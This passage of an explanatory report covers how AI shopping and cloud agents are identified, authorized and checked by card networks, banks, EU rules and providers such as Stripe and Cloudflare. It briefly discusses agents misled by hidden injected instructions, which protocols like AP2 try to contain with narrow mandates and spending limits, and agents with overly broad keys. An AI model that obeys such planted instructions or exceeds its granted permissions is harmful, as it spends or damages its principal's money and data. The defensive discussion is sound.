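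Visa, Mastercard and American Express all build on Web Bot Auth. Visa's version, the Trusted Agent Protocol, dates from October 2025. It adds a signed indication of whether the agent is browsing or ready to pay, and the message can include details that help the shop recognize an existing customer. The signature is valid only on a particular site and for a short time, so someone who intercepts it can't use it elsewhere.

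A plain Web Bot Auth signature identifies only the operator. If a million people use the same assistant, a shop may see the same operator's signature on all their requests. The shop can admit or block the assistant as a whole, but it needs something else to tell one customer from another.

### Identifying the person or company behind an agent

On August 4, 2026, the cloud company Cloudflare launched cloudflare.pay, an identifier for customers. *Cloudflare just launched a permanent ID tool and wallet for AI shopping* (Roberts, 2026) describes it as a permanent web address that software can read. A customer can assign the address to several agents, and shops can use it to confirm that an agent acts for that customer. Cloudflare also offers a wallet from which agents can pay. Customers may stay pseudonymous, so a shop might recognize a returning customer without knowing who they are. This could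 be enough to honor a loyalty discount, but the shop would not know whom to contact about an unpaid bill.

Card networks first check the agent and its operator. An agent must pass a security review before Mastercard certifies it and adds it to a list that shops can consult. Visa and American Express run similar programs, so an operator who wants to work with all three may have to prove the same things to each.

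Ant International, Mastercard and Visa want to reduce this duplication. They announced on September 10, 2026 that they had begun work on a shared framework for "know your agent" (KYA) checks. Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026) gives three parts of the plan:

- **Traceability.** Each agent has a link to a validated operator, cardholder or business.
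- **Certification.** Each agent undergoes an assessment against common security and behavior requirements.
- **Monitoring.** The firms keep evaluating the agent, using its identity and its transactions.

Visa, Mastercard and Ant International have so far agreed only to explore common principles, partly through an industry platform convened by Singapore's central bank. Under their announcement, each network will keep its own verification and decisions. Ant International's chief innovation officer, Jiang-Ming Yang, went further, telling CNBC that an agent registered with Ant wouldn't need to register again with Visa or Mastercard, according to The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*.

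Under the announced wording, an agent would meet the traceability requirement if it were linked to either a validated operator, the company that runs it, or a cardholder, the person who sent it shopping. A shop that knows an agent has passed a KYA check may therefore still not know who sent it. An agent with nobody behind it would fail unless a person or company agreed to register as its operator.

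Before the payment firms built their identifiers, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed giving one to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with the instance could look up information about it, such as its safety certifications, and an investigator could find out whom to contact after an incident. A shop could also block one malfunctioning session without blocking everyone else who uses the same assistant. However, the operator would have to issue and track a very large number of identifiers.

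*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard built on OAuth. Its design uses three linked tokens: one identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and a delegation token records what this user allows this agent to do. Because each of the shop's three questions has its own token, a service could require only the tokens it needs. The payment industry's tools are more piecemeal, with signed requests from one group, card tokens from another and mandates from a third, but they already connect to the systems that sellers use to collect money.

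### When the signature is valid but the purchase is wrong

Suppose the principal wants a stovetop kettle for a gas stove, but the agent chooses an electric one. The agent drafts a mandate with the electric kettle's name and product number, and the principal approves it without reading closely. The wrong kettle arrives even though every signature is valid and every field matches.

Signed proof of intent only partly solves the problem of AI "hallucinations", or confident mistakes, though AP2's documentation presents it as the answer. Once the principal has approved the mandate, the agent can't swap in a different product unnoticed. But the agent translates the principal's wishes into the mandate, and the only check on that translation is a person looking at a screen. People are used to clicking through such screens, and frequent requests for approval will probably make them less attentive.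 If a careless principal later disputes the purchase, the record of approval won't help them much, because it shows that they agreed to it.

Many wishes also don't fit into a mandate. The product condition in AP2 is a list of acceptable product numbers and quantities, so a principal who wants "a quiet kettle that will last" depends on the agent to decide which models qualify. Developers can define new conditions, but a firm must treat any condition it doesn't recognize as failed. Unusual conditions are therefore likely to stop legitimate orders until many firms support them. If a request isn't for a specific product, the shop can require the customer to come back and confirm.

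AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent attackers from misleading an agent with hidden instructions, and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The conditions are meant to limit the damage. A misled agent might still choose a poor kettle at an inflated price, but a single order shouldn't cost more than $80 or come from a shop that the principal hasn't approved. This is a reasonable goal, and a reason to keep permissions narrow. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still leaves time for the task, and the open mandates in its examples last one hour. A permission that runs until Friday is more convenient but gives an attacker much longer to exploit it.

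In *Agentic Protocol Fragility*, Massar accepts that AP2's signatures work within a single transaction, but argues that its mandates don't outlast the transaction and the agent that created them. Returns, warranty claims and disputes often come weeks later, from another device or through another service. The criticism concerns the older mandate types, but it still has force. The current version has signed receipts and names which parties may be able to supply the mandates and receipts as evidence, but how long to keep them and how to retrieve them are outside its scope. If the shop doesn't keep the checkout mandate and the customer has switched to another assistant, a dispute may begin with nobody able to produce it.

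Web Bot Auth has a different weakness in that agents don't have to sign their requests. An unsigned request may come from a person, an old-fashioned bot, or an agent whose operator prefers not to declare it. A shop may also fail to notice an agent in the customer's own browser, so it can be confident about the agents that identify themselves but can't conclude that everyone else is human. Operators may also see a disadvantage in signing, because a signature mainly makes an agent easier to block at shops that refuse agents, as Amazon does. They benefit from signing only where shops treat signed agents better, such as by letting them skip the CAPTCHA or finish a purchase.

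### Privacy

A permanent identifier could let shops and payment firms follow a person's purchases more easily than a card number does, especially if the person uses it everywhere. A detailed mandate could reveal more, including which shops the principal considered and which products they would have accepted. The spending limit is perhaps the most valuable detail, because a shop that knows a customer will pay up to $80 has a reason not to offer the kettle for $60.

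AP2 protects sensitive entries in a mandate mainly through selective disclosure. The mandate contains hashes in place of these entries, each computed with some random data so that nobody can work out the entry by guessing. When the agent presents the mandate, it reveals only the entries that the recipient needs. If the principal has approved three shops, each shop can verify that it is on the list without learning the names of the other two. The approval screen can also add fake hashes to hide how many entries there are. Having two separate mandates helps hide the spending limit from the shop, because the limit belongs in the payment mandate and the shop receives the checkout mandate.

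This protection depends on different companies filling the different roles. AP2 lets one company fill several, so a large retailer that processes its own payments could see both mandates. Other systems show the seller the limit from the start. According to Stripe's documentation, a seller can read the maximum amount from a Shared Payment Token. An operator that entered $80 as the maximum would therefore reveal the customer's budget to the shop, but it could avoid this by waiting for the final total and entering that instead.

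Mastercard expects shops to receive information about the customer's constraints in future, which it says will help them guide the agent to a successful purchase and notice when someone has tricked it. It also promises that each party will see only the minimum it needs. These aims conflict when the constraint is a budget. A shop needs to know that the payment will go through, which a token can establish, but it's hard to see why it needs to know how much more the customer would have paid.

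cloudflare.pay's pseudonymous option answers a different part of the objection, because a customer can have a stable identifier without giving the shop a name. It doesn't prevent the shop from linking all the purchases made under the identifier, and a delivery address will usually reveal who the customer is anyway.

### Who decides which agents to trust

The gatekeeping objection is that whoever keeps the list of approved agents also decides who may build one. Agents must be reviewed and registered before they can make purchases through the card networks' agent programs. A large AI company can absorb the cost, but a student who runs an open-source agent at home might not be able to, even if the agent is safe and buys only for its owner. Shared certification could make a refusal more serious, since other networks may rely on the same failed assessment.

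The usual reply is that the standards are open. Anyone can generate keys and sign requests under Web Bot Auth, and AP2 lets a shop trust the customer's credential without knowing who made the agent. Common certification should also spare small operators a separate review for every network. And the checks are meant to exclude some agents, since a shop couldn't use a list that admitted every agent to decide which ones to trust.

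The reply is stronger for the signatures than for the lists. An open standard lets the student's agent prove that it controls a certain key, but a shop that doesn't recognize the key can ignore it. The firms that run the lists also play a large part in writing the rules. At launch, the FIDO Alliance's working group on agent authentication had chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and representatives of Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's payments group. These companies have relevant expertise and an interest in preventing fraud, but they also have an interest in which agents their customers use. Neither the open standards nor the September KYA announcement gives a rejected operator a right to appeal.

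So far, no company controls the only list of approved agents. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win, and PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) reports that Meta and the AI company Sierra are drafting another standard, with Shopify, Stripe and Walmart among their partners. Competition lets an operator rejected from one list try another, but it also gives each shop more systems to support. Many shops will probably leave this to a payment firm. In April 2026, Visa launched a service that lets a shop accept agent payments under several protocols, including ACP and UCP, through one connection. The payment firm's choice of which agents to support may then matter more to a small shop than the shop's own choice.

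## Which checks do banks and payment firms make?

The checks that banks make are much older than mandates and lists of approved agents, which are new and mostly voluntary. The law requires many of these checks. Banks check customers when they open an account and when they pay, and continue checking afterwards, usually without the customer noticing. Nobody designed these checks for agents, so some hardly affect an agent, while others stop it until its principal responds by phone.

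### Opening an account

The US requirement for a customer identification program (CIP) dates from a 2003 joint rule, the Department of the Treasury's *Customer Identification Programs for Banks, Savings Associations, Credit Unions*. It covers savings associations and credit unions as well as banks, as confirmed by the *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements* from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that fights money laundering.

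A bank must normally collect a customer's identifying details before opening an account, but the rule in the eCFR lets it verify them within a reasonable time afterward. Each bank sets the terms on which the customer may use the account in the meantime and decides when to close it if verification fails. An agent could therefore lose its means of payment halfway through a task because of a problem with its principal's documents.

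A bank may rely on another financial institution's identity check only if that institution has an anti-money-laundering program, is supervised by a federal financial regulator and certifies its program to the bank every year. An AI company that has verified its users would not normally qualify. A bank could hire such a company to collect customers' details, but the bank would remain responsible for the result.

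Verifying that a company exists reveals little about who controls it, so a separate US rule requires banks to identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or run it, when it opens an account. The bank must identify everyone who owns at least 25% of the company, plus one person with significant responsibility for managing it. If three founders own 40%, 40% and 20% of a company, the bank identifies the two larger owners and one manager, who may be any of the three. Some companies are exempt, including those listed on major US stock exchanges. Banks must also keep this information up to date, according to the risk each customer presents.

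An account that a company gives to its agent can therefore usually be traced to at least one named human. But the identification rules don't require the bank to record whether that person or a piece of software places the company's orders.

### Why an agent cannot open a bank account in its own name

Under US anti-money-laundering regulations, only a "person" can be a bank's customer, meaning an individual, corporation, partnership, trust or other body that the law recognizes. An AI agent is none of these, so if someone opens an account for an agent to use, the customer is that individual or their company. Similarly, an adult who opens an account for a minor becomes the customer.

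The rule is flexible in other respects. Someone without a street address can give the address of a relative or another contact, and someone waiting for a taxpayer number can open an account by showing that they have applied for one. A foreign business without an identification number can supply other government documents that certify its existence. These exceptions don't help software, because each applies only to a person or organization that already has a legal identity.

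Banks check identity mainly so that they and investigators can find somebody if the money turns out to be stolen. An account with no person behind it would defeat that purpose. Giving agents their own accounts might make their spending easier to trace, since it would no longer be mixed with their principals' purchases, but a separate account or card in the principal's name achieves much the same thing.

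### Sanctions screening

Unlike CIP rules, which apply to banks, US sanctions apply to every American person and company, including shops. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of people and organizations with whom Americans generally may not do business. The ban also covers companies that are at least half owned by listed parties. Banks typically check customers' names against the list when customers open accounts and again when the list changes, and they screen the parties to international transfers. The CIP rule separately requires banks to check customers against any list of suspected terrorists that the Treasury designates for this purpose.

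Banks and payment firms screen the principal and the seller, not the agent. Screening software looks for similar spellings, and many people share a name, so a false match can still delay an agent's purchase. Someone at the bank then has to compare other details, such as dates of birth, and may need to ask the customer for more information.

An agent told to find the cheapest supplier could also choose one that its principal is not legally allowed to pay. The bank may block the transfer, but the principal can't rely on that screening, because OFAC can impose civil penalties even on a buyer who didn't know the supplier was under sanctions. A company that lets agents choose foreign suppliers would be wise to screen each supplier before an agent can order from it.

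### Fraud scoring

Most card payments go through a fraud check that the customer never sees. While the shop waits for approval, the card network and the issuing bank estimate how likely it is that a thief is using the card. They consider the amount, the type of shop, the country, recent purchases and, where available, information about the device. The bank uses the resulting score to decide whether to approve the payment, decline it or ask for more proof.

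Screening payments is one of the oldest uses of AI in finance. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note, traces it to American Express software of the 1980s that applied fixed if-then rules. In the 1990s, banks began to use neural networks, which learn patterns from past transactions. Mastercard's Decision Intelligence system now scores a card payment within milliseconds, and Visa has a similar service for transfers between bank accounts.

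Davidovic and Tourpe warn that fraud models based on human behavior become ineffective when agents start the payments. Banks, like shops' bot defenses, can find a legitimate agent's behavior odd, for example when the agent buys from an unfamiliar shop at three in the morning. "Ineffective" may be too strong, because scoring models can learn from the large amount of data that agents' purchases will produce. In the meantime, banks will probably decline some legitimate orders, and they may miss some fraud if they start treating odd behavior as normal. Payment tokens issued specifically for agents should help, because the bank can then see that software is making the payment and judge it by different standards.

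### 3-D Secure

3-D Secure is a system that lets a shop ask the issuing bank to authenticate the cardholder before an online payment. Customers know it under brand names such as Visa Secure and Mastercard Identity Check. An order for the kettle would go through these steps:

1. The shop's payment software sends the bank the price and details of the order and the buyer's device. The message travels through the card network.
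2. The bank's software assesses the risk. If the risk is low, the bank can authenticate the purchase without involving the customer, in what the industry calls a frictionless flow.
3. If the risk is higher, the bank issues a challenge. The customer approves the purchase in the bank's app or enters a one-time code.
4. The bank returns a coded proof of the result, and the shop attaches it to the ordinary request for payment. The bank can still decline that request, for instance if the customer has too little credit.

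An agent can complete a frictionless purchase alone. The shop mainly learns that the bank found nothing unusual about the device or the order, which is weak evidence that the cardholder was present. A challenge is meant to involve the cardholder, but how well it does so depends on the method. A fingerprint in the bank's app is much stronger evidence that a person was involved than a code sent by text message, because other software may also be able to read the messages.

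Newer versions of 3-D Secure also support decoupled authentication, in which the bank contacts the cardholder separately, without anyone having to be at the checkout. The shop can allow up to seven days for a reply, so an agent could place an order overnight and the cardholder could approve it the next morning. This suits agents well if the bank and shop both support it and the shop is willing to hold the order.

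### Strong customer authentication in Europe

In the US, using 3-D Secure is largely a business decision. In the European Union, the second Payment Services Directive requires payers to prove their identity with at least two independent factors for many electronic payments, unless an exemption applies. The factors must come from different categories: something only the payer knows, such as a password; something only the payer has, such as a phone; and something the payer is, such as a fingerprint. Banks commonly use 3-D Secure to meet this requirement, known as strong customer authentication, for online card payments. The requirement applies fully when the payer's bank and the shop's payment firm are both in the European Economic Area.

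For online payments, the bank must also tie the customer's approval to a specific amount and payee, which lawyers call dynamic linking. If the kettle costs €60, the bank has to show the customer the amount and the shop, and generate an authentication code that works only for that amount and shop. If the agent or the shop changes the total to €95, or someone redirects the money to another seller, the code becomes invalid. The agent also can't reuse the code for its next purchase.

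Dynamic linking conflicts with the most ambitious use of agents, in which the principal sets conditions and leaves. Suppose a principal uses a fingerprint to approve a mandate that allows any of three shops and any price up to €80, and the agent finds a kettle two days later. When the principal gave approval, there was no final price or single payee to link to it. The existing rules allow some card payments with an unknown final amount, such as a hotel booking, if the payer agrees to the exact sum that the bank will block. An open choice of shops is much harder to fit within those rules. On a strict reading, the fingerprint doesn't authenticate the later payment, so the agent needs an exemption or the principal has to come back to approve it.

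### When an agent can pay without asking

European rules contain several exemptions, and an agent can benefit from them even though lawmakers wrote them to save people time:

- **Small payments.** A bank may skip authentication for online payments of up to €30. It must eventually authenticate the payer again, after either €100 in total or five payments, depending on which limit it uses.
- **Low-risk payments.** Payment firms with low fraud rates may skip it for larger sums. For cards, the ceiling is €100 if fraud is at most 0.13% of the value of the firm's payments, €250 at 0.06% and €500 at 0.01%.
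- **Trusted payees.** The customer can put a shop on a list held by the bank. Adding it requires authentication, but later payments to it may not.
- **Repeated payments.** The customer authenticates the first in a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee, such as a fixed subscription.
- **Corporate payments.** Companies can use dedicated payment systems if the regulator is satisfied that these are at least as secure.

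The €60 kettle is too expensive for the small-payment exemption but could qualify for the low-risk one. But a firm that claims the low-risk exemption must look for warning signs, including unusual spending, an unusual device and an abnormal location. A browser agent in a data center may show several of these signs. The bank can also refuse any exemption and demand authentication, so an agent can never be sure of completing a payment without a person's help.

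Payments that the seller starts fall largely outside the requirement. The customer authenticates once when agreeing to the arrangement, and the seller can then charge the card without the customer present, even if the amounts vary. This works for a weekly grocery order from one supermarket or a metered bill, but it works poorly when a shopping agent buys from a shop it has just found, because the customer has no prior agreement with that shop. Labeling such an order as seller-initiated would be hard to justify, since the customer's agent started the purchase.

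When an exemption applies, dynamic linking doesn't protect the customer either. The customer hasn't approved the €60 price with a code, so no code becomes invalid when the price rises to €95. An agent that pays on its own therefore needs other controls, such as a spending limit or a payment token restricted to one shop.

### The new EU payment rules

The EU is replacing this directive with a new directive and a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a deal in November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. The Council adopted the texts on October 29, 2026, by 27 votes to 0, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) had expected formal adoption in spring 2026. Parliament's economic committee approved the regulation on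 December 1, and a final vote is due on December 14, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026).

As of December 5, the new rules are not yet law. The Portugal Brief reports that the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force. *Ue*, a story from the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, describes a gradual start 18 to 21 months after publication. If the regulation is published early in 2027, most of the rules should apply in the second half of 2028. Until then, the current rules apply to agents in Europe.

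Strong customer authentication will remain. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the agreed text is more precise about when authentication is required and clearer about seller-initiated payments. Banks will have to offer authentication free of charge and provide methods that don't depend solely on a smartphone. This should help people without smartphones, but a person will still have to authenticate.

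Customers will also be able to set a maximum for each payment method, either per transaction or per period, and the bank may not change it on its own. If a customer raises the limit through an app or by phone, the increase takes effect after a delay, which is four hours by default. Customers can shorten the delay or switch it off, but that change is also delayed. EU lawmakers wanted to stop fraudsters from talking people into emptying their accounts. The limits and the delay would suit agents too, because a limit per period also covers a series of small purchases, and a misled agent with access to the banking app couldn't raise the limit and spend the money at once.

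Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also compared the payee's name with the account number before a customer sends a transfer in euros. Portugal's central bank runs one such service, which handled 404 million payments in its first year. The new regulation will extend the check to all credit transfers 27 months after it enters into force. The check could help an agent that pays invoices, since a criminal may have put a different account number on a genuine-looking bill. A warning that the names don't match helps only if the agent then stops the payment or asks its principal what to do.

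### Monitoring after the payment

Banks keep checking payments after approving them. The anti-money-laundering rules in the eCFR require US banks to conduct ongoing monitoring to identify and report suspicious transactions. Fraud scoring mainly estimates how likely a single payment is to be genuine, while monitoring looks for patterns across days or months, such as deposits that are moved out immediately, many payments just below a reporting threshold, or activity that doesn't fit the customer's stated business.

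Software usually flags suspicious transactions, and an employee investigates them. If the transactions total at least $5,000 and the bank has reason to suspect a crime, it generally has to file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN within 30 days of detecting the facts, or within 60 days if it can't identify a suspect. The bank isn't allowed to tell the customer about the report, so neither an agent nor its principal would learn of it.

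An agent making legal purchases could trigger such an alert. For example, it might split a large order among twenty sellers, pay them all within a minute and repeat this every night, which few households do. The bank will probably ask the account holder to explain, and "my agent did it" is a weak answer without a record of what the agent bought and why. A signed mandate or an order log would help. Conversely, an agent that buys something illegal in ordinary amounts from an ordinary-looking shop may never attract attention.

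A bank that files a suspicious activity report may restrict the account under its contract with the customer, often until the customer answers some questions, but the report itself doesn't freeze the account. The bank may also close an account if it can't verify the customer's identity. Under sanctions law, it must block a listed party's property and report it to OFAC, and it generally can't release the money without permission. Any of these measures can stop every payment that depends on the account, including an agent's payments with an otherwise valid token. The agent has no standing of its own to challenge the decision, so its principal has to contact the bank.

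### The IMF note and central banks

Davidovic and Tourpe write that identity checks and authentication fit agents badly because they assume a human user who explicitly approves each transaction. Most payment systems also require that a payment be traceable to an instruction from the account holder or a legally recognized representative, but an agent with a broad mandate may make a payment that no one specifically ordered. The two economists' note gives their own views, which are not necessarily the IMF's.

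One proposal would divide a payment into three layers. In the first, an agent interprets what its principal wants, compares offers and proposes a payment. In the second, ordinary program code checks the proposal against the mandate, the spending limit, sanctions lists and other fixed rules, then either authorizes it or sends it back. In the third, the payment system moves the money without reinterpreting anything. Unpredictable behavior by the AI model is acceptable in the first layer because the model can't authorize or carry out a payment.

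This division is sensible, and AP2 already works in a similar way. But the note describes it as a design principle and includes no test of how many bad payments it would prevent. Like a mandate, the second layer can enforce only the wishes that someone has written down.

For risky or high-value payments, Davidovic and Tourpe recommend human approval, with a way to override the agent. They also recommend "kill switches" that can interrupt agents before a payment becomes final. They acknowledge that people may be unable to respond in time when many things go wrong at once, and that an attacker could misuse a badly designed switch to shut down legitimate payments. They therefore favor several graduated controls, spread across different firms, over a single off switch.

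The note also covers a danger that checks on individual customers can't detect. If many agents use similar models, they may all pay at the same moment. Even if each payment is legitimate and within its limit, together they could overload a payment system or leave banks short of ready money. Shopping agents probably don't yet buy enough to cause this. Agents that manage large payments for companies and banks could cause it sooner.

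Davidovic and Tourpe cite 2025 research by the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. In it, AI systems managing a bank's cash kept precautionary reserves and paid urgent bills first, without special training. Citing the Bank of England (2026), they also warn that waiting for human approval can itself cause a cash shortage. That is a reason to set the approval threshold carefully, but the risk hardly applies to a household buying a kettle.

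The note suggests that regulators use supervised trials before agent payments become widely available, and require financial agents to have verifiable identities linked to legal entities. The identity requirement would extend "know your customer" (KYC) checks to agents without treating them as customers. Singapore has published a framework for agents in general, which recommends limiting their powers and defining when a human must approve their actions. It gives organizations guidance on using agents responsibly, and does not replace a bank's duty to identify its customers.

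Most existing checks identify a person, a company or a device. An agent's activity may show up in several of them, but none requires the bank to find out which agent made a payment.

| Check | Who makes it | When | Whom or what it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Bank | Before and soon after account opening | The person or company, not the agent |
| Beneficial-owner check | Bank | When a company becomes a customer, with later updates | The people who own or run the company |
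| Sanctions screening | Mainly banks, though sanctions bind other firms too | At account opening, after list changes and during some payments | The person or company, by name |
| Fraud scoring | Card network and issuing bank | During a card payment | Nobody for certain; it may recognize the device, or an agent that uses a special token |
| 3-D Secure without a challenge | Issuing bank, at the shop's request | Before an online card payment | Mainly the device |
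| 3-D Secure with a challenge | Issuing bank, at the shop's request | Before an online card payment | The person, through an app or code |
| Strong customer authentication | Usually the payer's bank | At login and for many electronic payments in Europe | The person, through two factors |
| Payee name check | The payer's and payee's banks | Before a euro transfer | The recipient, not the payer or agent |
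| Transaction monitoring | Bank | During and after payments | The account holder, through activity on the account |
| Suspicious activity report | Bank, which sends it to FinCEN | Usually within 30 days of detection | The suspected person or company, if known |

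## How does an agent order servers and other cloud services?

An agent with a working API key can rent a server more easily than it can buy household goods. A person has usually had to open the account, but since April 2026 Stripe and Cloudflare have let agents do most of that work too.

### Renting a server with an existing account

Suppose a company's agent needs a server for an hour to test a program. It sends the provider a request with the type of server, the location, the software to install and the company's API key. The provider's software checks that the key is valid and permits this action, that the account is within its limits, and that a suitable machine is free. It then starts the server and returns the address, usually within minutes.

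Nobody checks identity when an agent orders a server, and the company's bank isn't involved until the provider charges the company's card, typically once a month. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* explains that customers pay for each second a server runs, with a minimum of 60 seconds. The bank's fraud check may therefore come weeks after the server has finished its work. The controls that can stop an agent in time are the permissions on its key, spending limits, quotas, and the provider's abuse monitoring.

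A key with full access lets an agent do almost anything the account holder can do, including deleting the company's data. Most providers also issue narrower keys. A testing agent, for example, might get a key that can start and stop servers in a test project but can't reach the customer database. Many developers still use full-access keys. According to Firerun's *Vercel Connect Now Mints a Separate Stripe Key for Each Agent* (2026), the hosting company Vercel says most apps and agents that use Stripe run on Stripe's default key, which has full access to the Stripe account. In October, Vercel began creating a restricted Stripe key for each agent or task, so that an agent writing a daily revenue report can only read charges.

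Account holders also need a quick way to replace a stolen key. E2B rents out sandboxes, isolated virtual machines where agents can run code. Yip describes a single command that issues a new key and revokes the old one in *E2B sandboxes are now available through Stripe Projects*. When a developer replaces one of Vercel's Stripe keys, the old key can stay valid for up to 24 hours. This avoids breaking programs that still use the old key, but a thief can also keep using it during that time.

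### Budgets that warn and budgets that stop

A cloud budget often alerts customers to their spending but doesn't cap it. Google Cloud describes its budgets as a way to stay informed about how spending compares with plans. If an agent starts twenty servers by mistake on Friday evening and nobody reads the alert, the servers could still be running on Monday.

Many developers want providers to enforce a spending limit. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Introduces Temporary Accounts for Autonomous Worker Deployment* reports that when Cloudflare announced a new service for agents in June 2026, the programmer Simon Willison commented that the company still hadn't shipped "the most valuable possible feature", hard billing caps.

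Google's free trial is an example of a hard cap. A new customer gets $300 of credit for 90 days. When the credit or the time runs out, Google stops everything the customer has running, and it deletes the stopped resources if the customer doesn't upgrade within another 30 days. That is fine for an experiment, but a shop would probably prefer a warning to losing its website on a day when it gets more visitors than expected. An agent's test servers and a company's main website therefore need different limits, and ideally different accounts.

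### Quotas

A quota limits how much a customer can rent at once, whatever they are willing to pay. AWS measures this in virtual processors, each a share of a physical one. In AWS's European cloud, an account can by default run standard servers with a total of five virtual processors. One standard server that AWS uses as an example has eight, so a new customer couldn't start even one. The default is zero for the families of servers that contain AI chips.

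An order that would exceed the customer's quota fails, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*. AWS raises quotas automatically as a customer uses more, and customers can also request an increase. Software can submit these requests, but AWS reviews every one and requires a separate request for each region. An agent can therefore ask for a higher quota without its principal's help, but AWS decides whether to grant it.

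Google has a similar system. Google Cloud's *Allocation quotas* tells customers to request one quota for AI chips by model and region, and a second, global quota for the total number of chips. Google says it sets quotas partly to protect other users from unforeseen spikes in usage. An approved quota doesn't guarantee that a chip will be available.

Some customers can't get even one GPU. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a post on Google's developer forum, someone adapting a Korean text-to-speech model asked for one. The web page offered a new value "between 0 and 0", and the command-line tool automatically rejected the request. In another post, *GPU Quota increase beyond 0*, a user named miend reports automatic refusals despite a long billing history. Google's sales staff told miend they couldn't help because the project was personal and not part of an organization.

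Two complaints don't show how often this happens, but they suggest that a quota partly serves as an identity check, since the provider considers what kind of customer is asking and how long they have been paying. A new account is therefore of little use for getting AI chips from the largest providers, even if an agent opened it easily.

Providers also restrict uses that are prone to abuse. Google bars trial customers from mining cryptocurrency. AWS by default blocks the port that servers use to send email directly, which makes its servers less useful to spammers. Providers can suspend an account if its traffic looks like an attack or if other companies complain. They can do this without knowing who the customer is, but they may mistake an honest agent for an attacker. For example, checking ten thousand websites for broken links may look much like scanning them for security weaknesses.

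### Opening an account at AWS or Google Cloud

AWS's sign-up form is designed for a person who can enter a phone code and, in some cases, solve a CAPTCHA. The customer also chooses a personal or business account and accepts AWS's customer agreement. Activation can take up to 24 hours. If it is delayed, AWS advises customers to check for emails requesting more information. An agent with access to its principal's inbox might notice such an email, but it would still need the principal to supply the information.

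Google asks for a credit card or another payment method, even for the free trial, and says it uses the payment details to verify the customer's identity. It places a temporary hold of up to $1 on the card. Customers in some countries may also have to verify a bank account. The billing profile includes a name and address, plus a tax number where the law requires one. Trial customers must move to a paid account before they can add AI chips to their servers or request a higher quota.

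Like AWS, Google relies heavily on the card's issuing bank to check a customer's identity, although the law may require more in some places. As of May 2026, AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure still required a person to create the account, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy*.

### Stripe Projects

On April 30, 2026, Cloudflare began letting agents open accounts through Stripe Projects, a service that connects developers and their agents to many providers. Suppose a developer asks an agent to build a website and publish it at a new address. Cloudflare (2026) divides what follows into discovery, authorization and payment:

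1. The developer installs Stripe's command-line tool and signs in to Stripe.
2. For discovery, the agent requests a catalog of services and picks the ones it needs, such as web hosting and a domain name.
3. For authorization, Stripe tells Cloudflare who the developer is. If the developer's email address has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one. If it does, the developer approves the agent's access through OAuth.
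4. For payment, Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token. If the developer has no payment method on file, the agent asks them to add one. The agent never receives the card number.
5. Cloudflare returns an API token, and the agent uses it to publish the site.

A person must also accept Cloudflare's terms of service. Otherwise the agent can complete the whole process without anyone visiting a sign-up page.

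Stripe Projects had 49 providers in June 2026, 16 of them new, according to Banna's *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*. Stripe now lists more than 60. The June update also let developers create separate credentials for development and for the live product. Agents use the development credentials by default, so an agent that makes a mistake shouldn't be able to damage the live product. As of July, Stripe still called the service a developer preview.

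#### What Stripe vouches for

An orchestrator is a platform that vouches for a signed-in user to other providers so that an agent can open accounts and pay there. Yip explains that E2B accepts Stripe in this role because Stripe already knows who the developer is and has their payment method.

Stripe may not have verified who the user is. Under its terms for Projects, Stripe (2026) bars minors and people under sanctions and reserves the right to verify a user's identity, but it doesn't commit to always doing so. It may give the provider the user's name, email address, Stripe account number and payment token. A provider that relies on Stripe therefore learns about as much as it would from an ordinary sign-up form. It also gets a payment method that Stripe can charge, but no longer has the small obstacles, such as a phone code, that used to slow down anyone opening many accounts.

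Cloudflare says any platform with signed-in users can be an orchestrator, and invites interested companies to email it. It has acted as one itself, letting its customers create databases at PlanetScale and pay for them through Cloudflare. Its announcement sets no conditions comparable to the strict ones under which a US bank may rely on another institution's identity check. If many platforms become orchestrators, a dishonest customer may look for the one with the weakest identity checks.

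Stripe also lets other platforms build on its system. Stripe's *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform* requires the platform to match each signed-in user to a workspace and to the Stripe account that owns the services and the payment profile. A mistake here could let one customer's agent spend another customer's money.

The orchestrator may influence which companies get the business. Stripe instructs coding agents to check the Projects catalog first when a user wants access to an outside service, rather than telling the user to sign up manually. The agent may then choose a provider that the developer has never heard of. Stripe's terms disclaim any screening of providers for quality, security or legal compliance, so a listing in the catalog isn't a recommendation. The developer's contract is with the provider, not with Stripe.

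#### The $100 limit

By default, Stripe limits the agent to $100 a month at any one provider, according to Cloudflare. The amount seems to vary, however. Kernel, which rents out browsers for agents, lists the default as "often $50" in its documentation. Kernel's Start-Up plan costs $200 a month, so under either default the charge would fail unless the developer first raised the limit.

The default only loosely limits total spending. An agent could spend $100 at each of 60 providers, or $6,000 in a month. Developers can also set a global limit, but Stripe gives precedence to any limit for a particular provider. If a developer sets a global limit of $200 and later allows $500 for a database company, the agent may therefore be able to spend more than $200.

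Some bills may also fall outside the limit. Stripe's agreement with providers requires them to use its payment service for the initial sale but not for later charges that arise from their own relationship with the customer (Stripe, 2026). An existing Kernel customer with a card on file may continue to pay Kernel directly, and those payments presumably fall outside the limit on Stripe's token.

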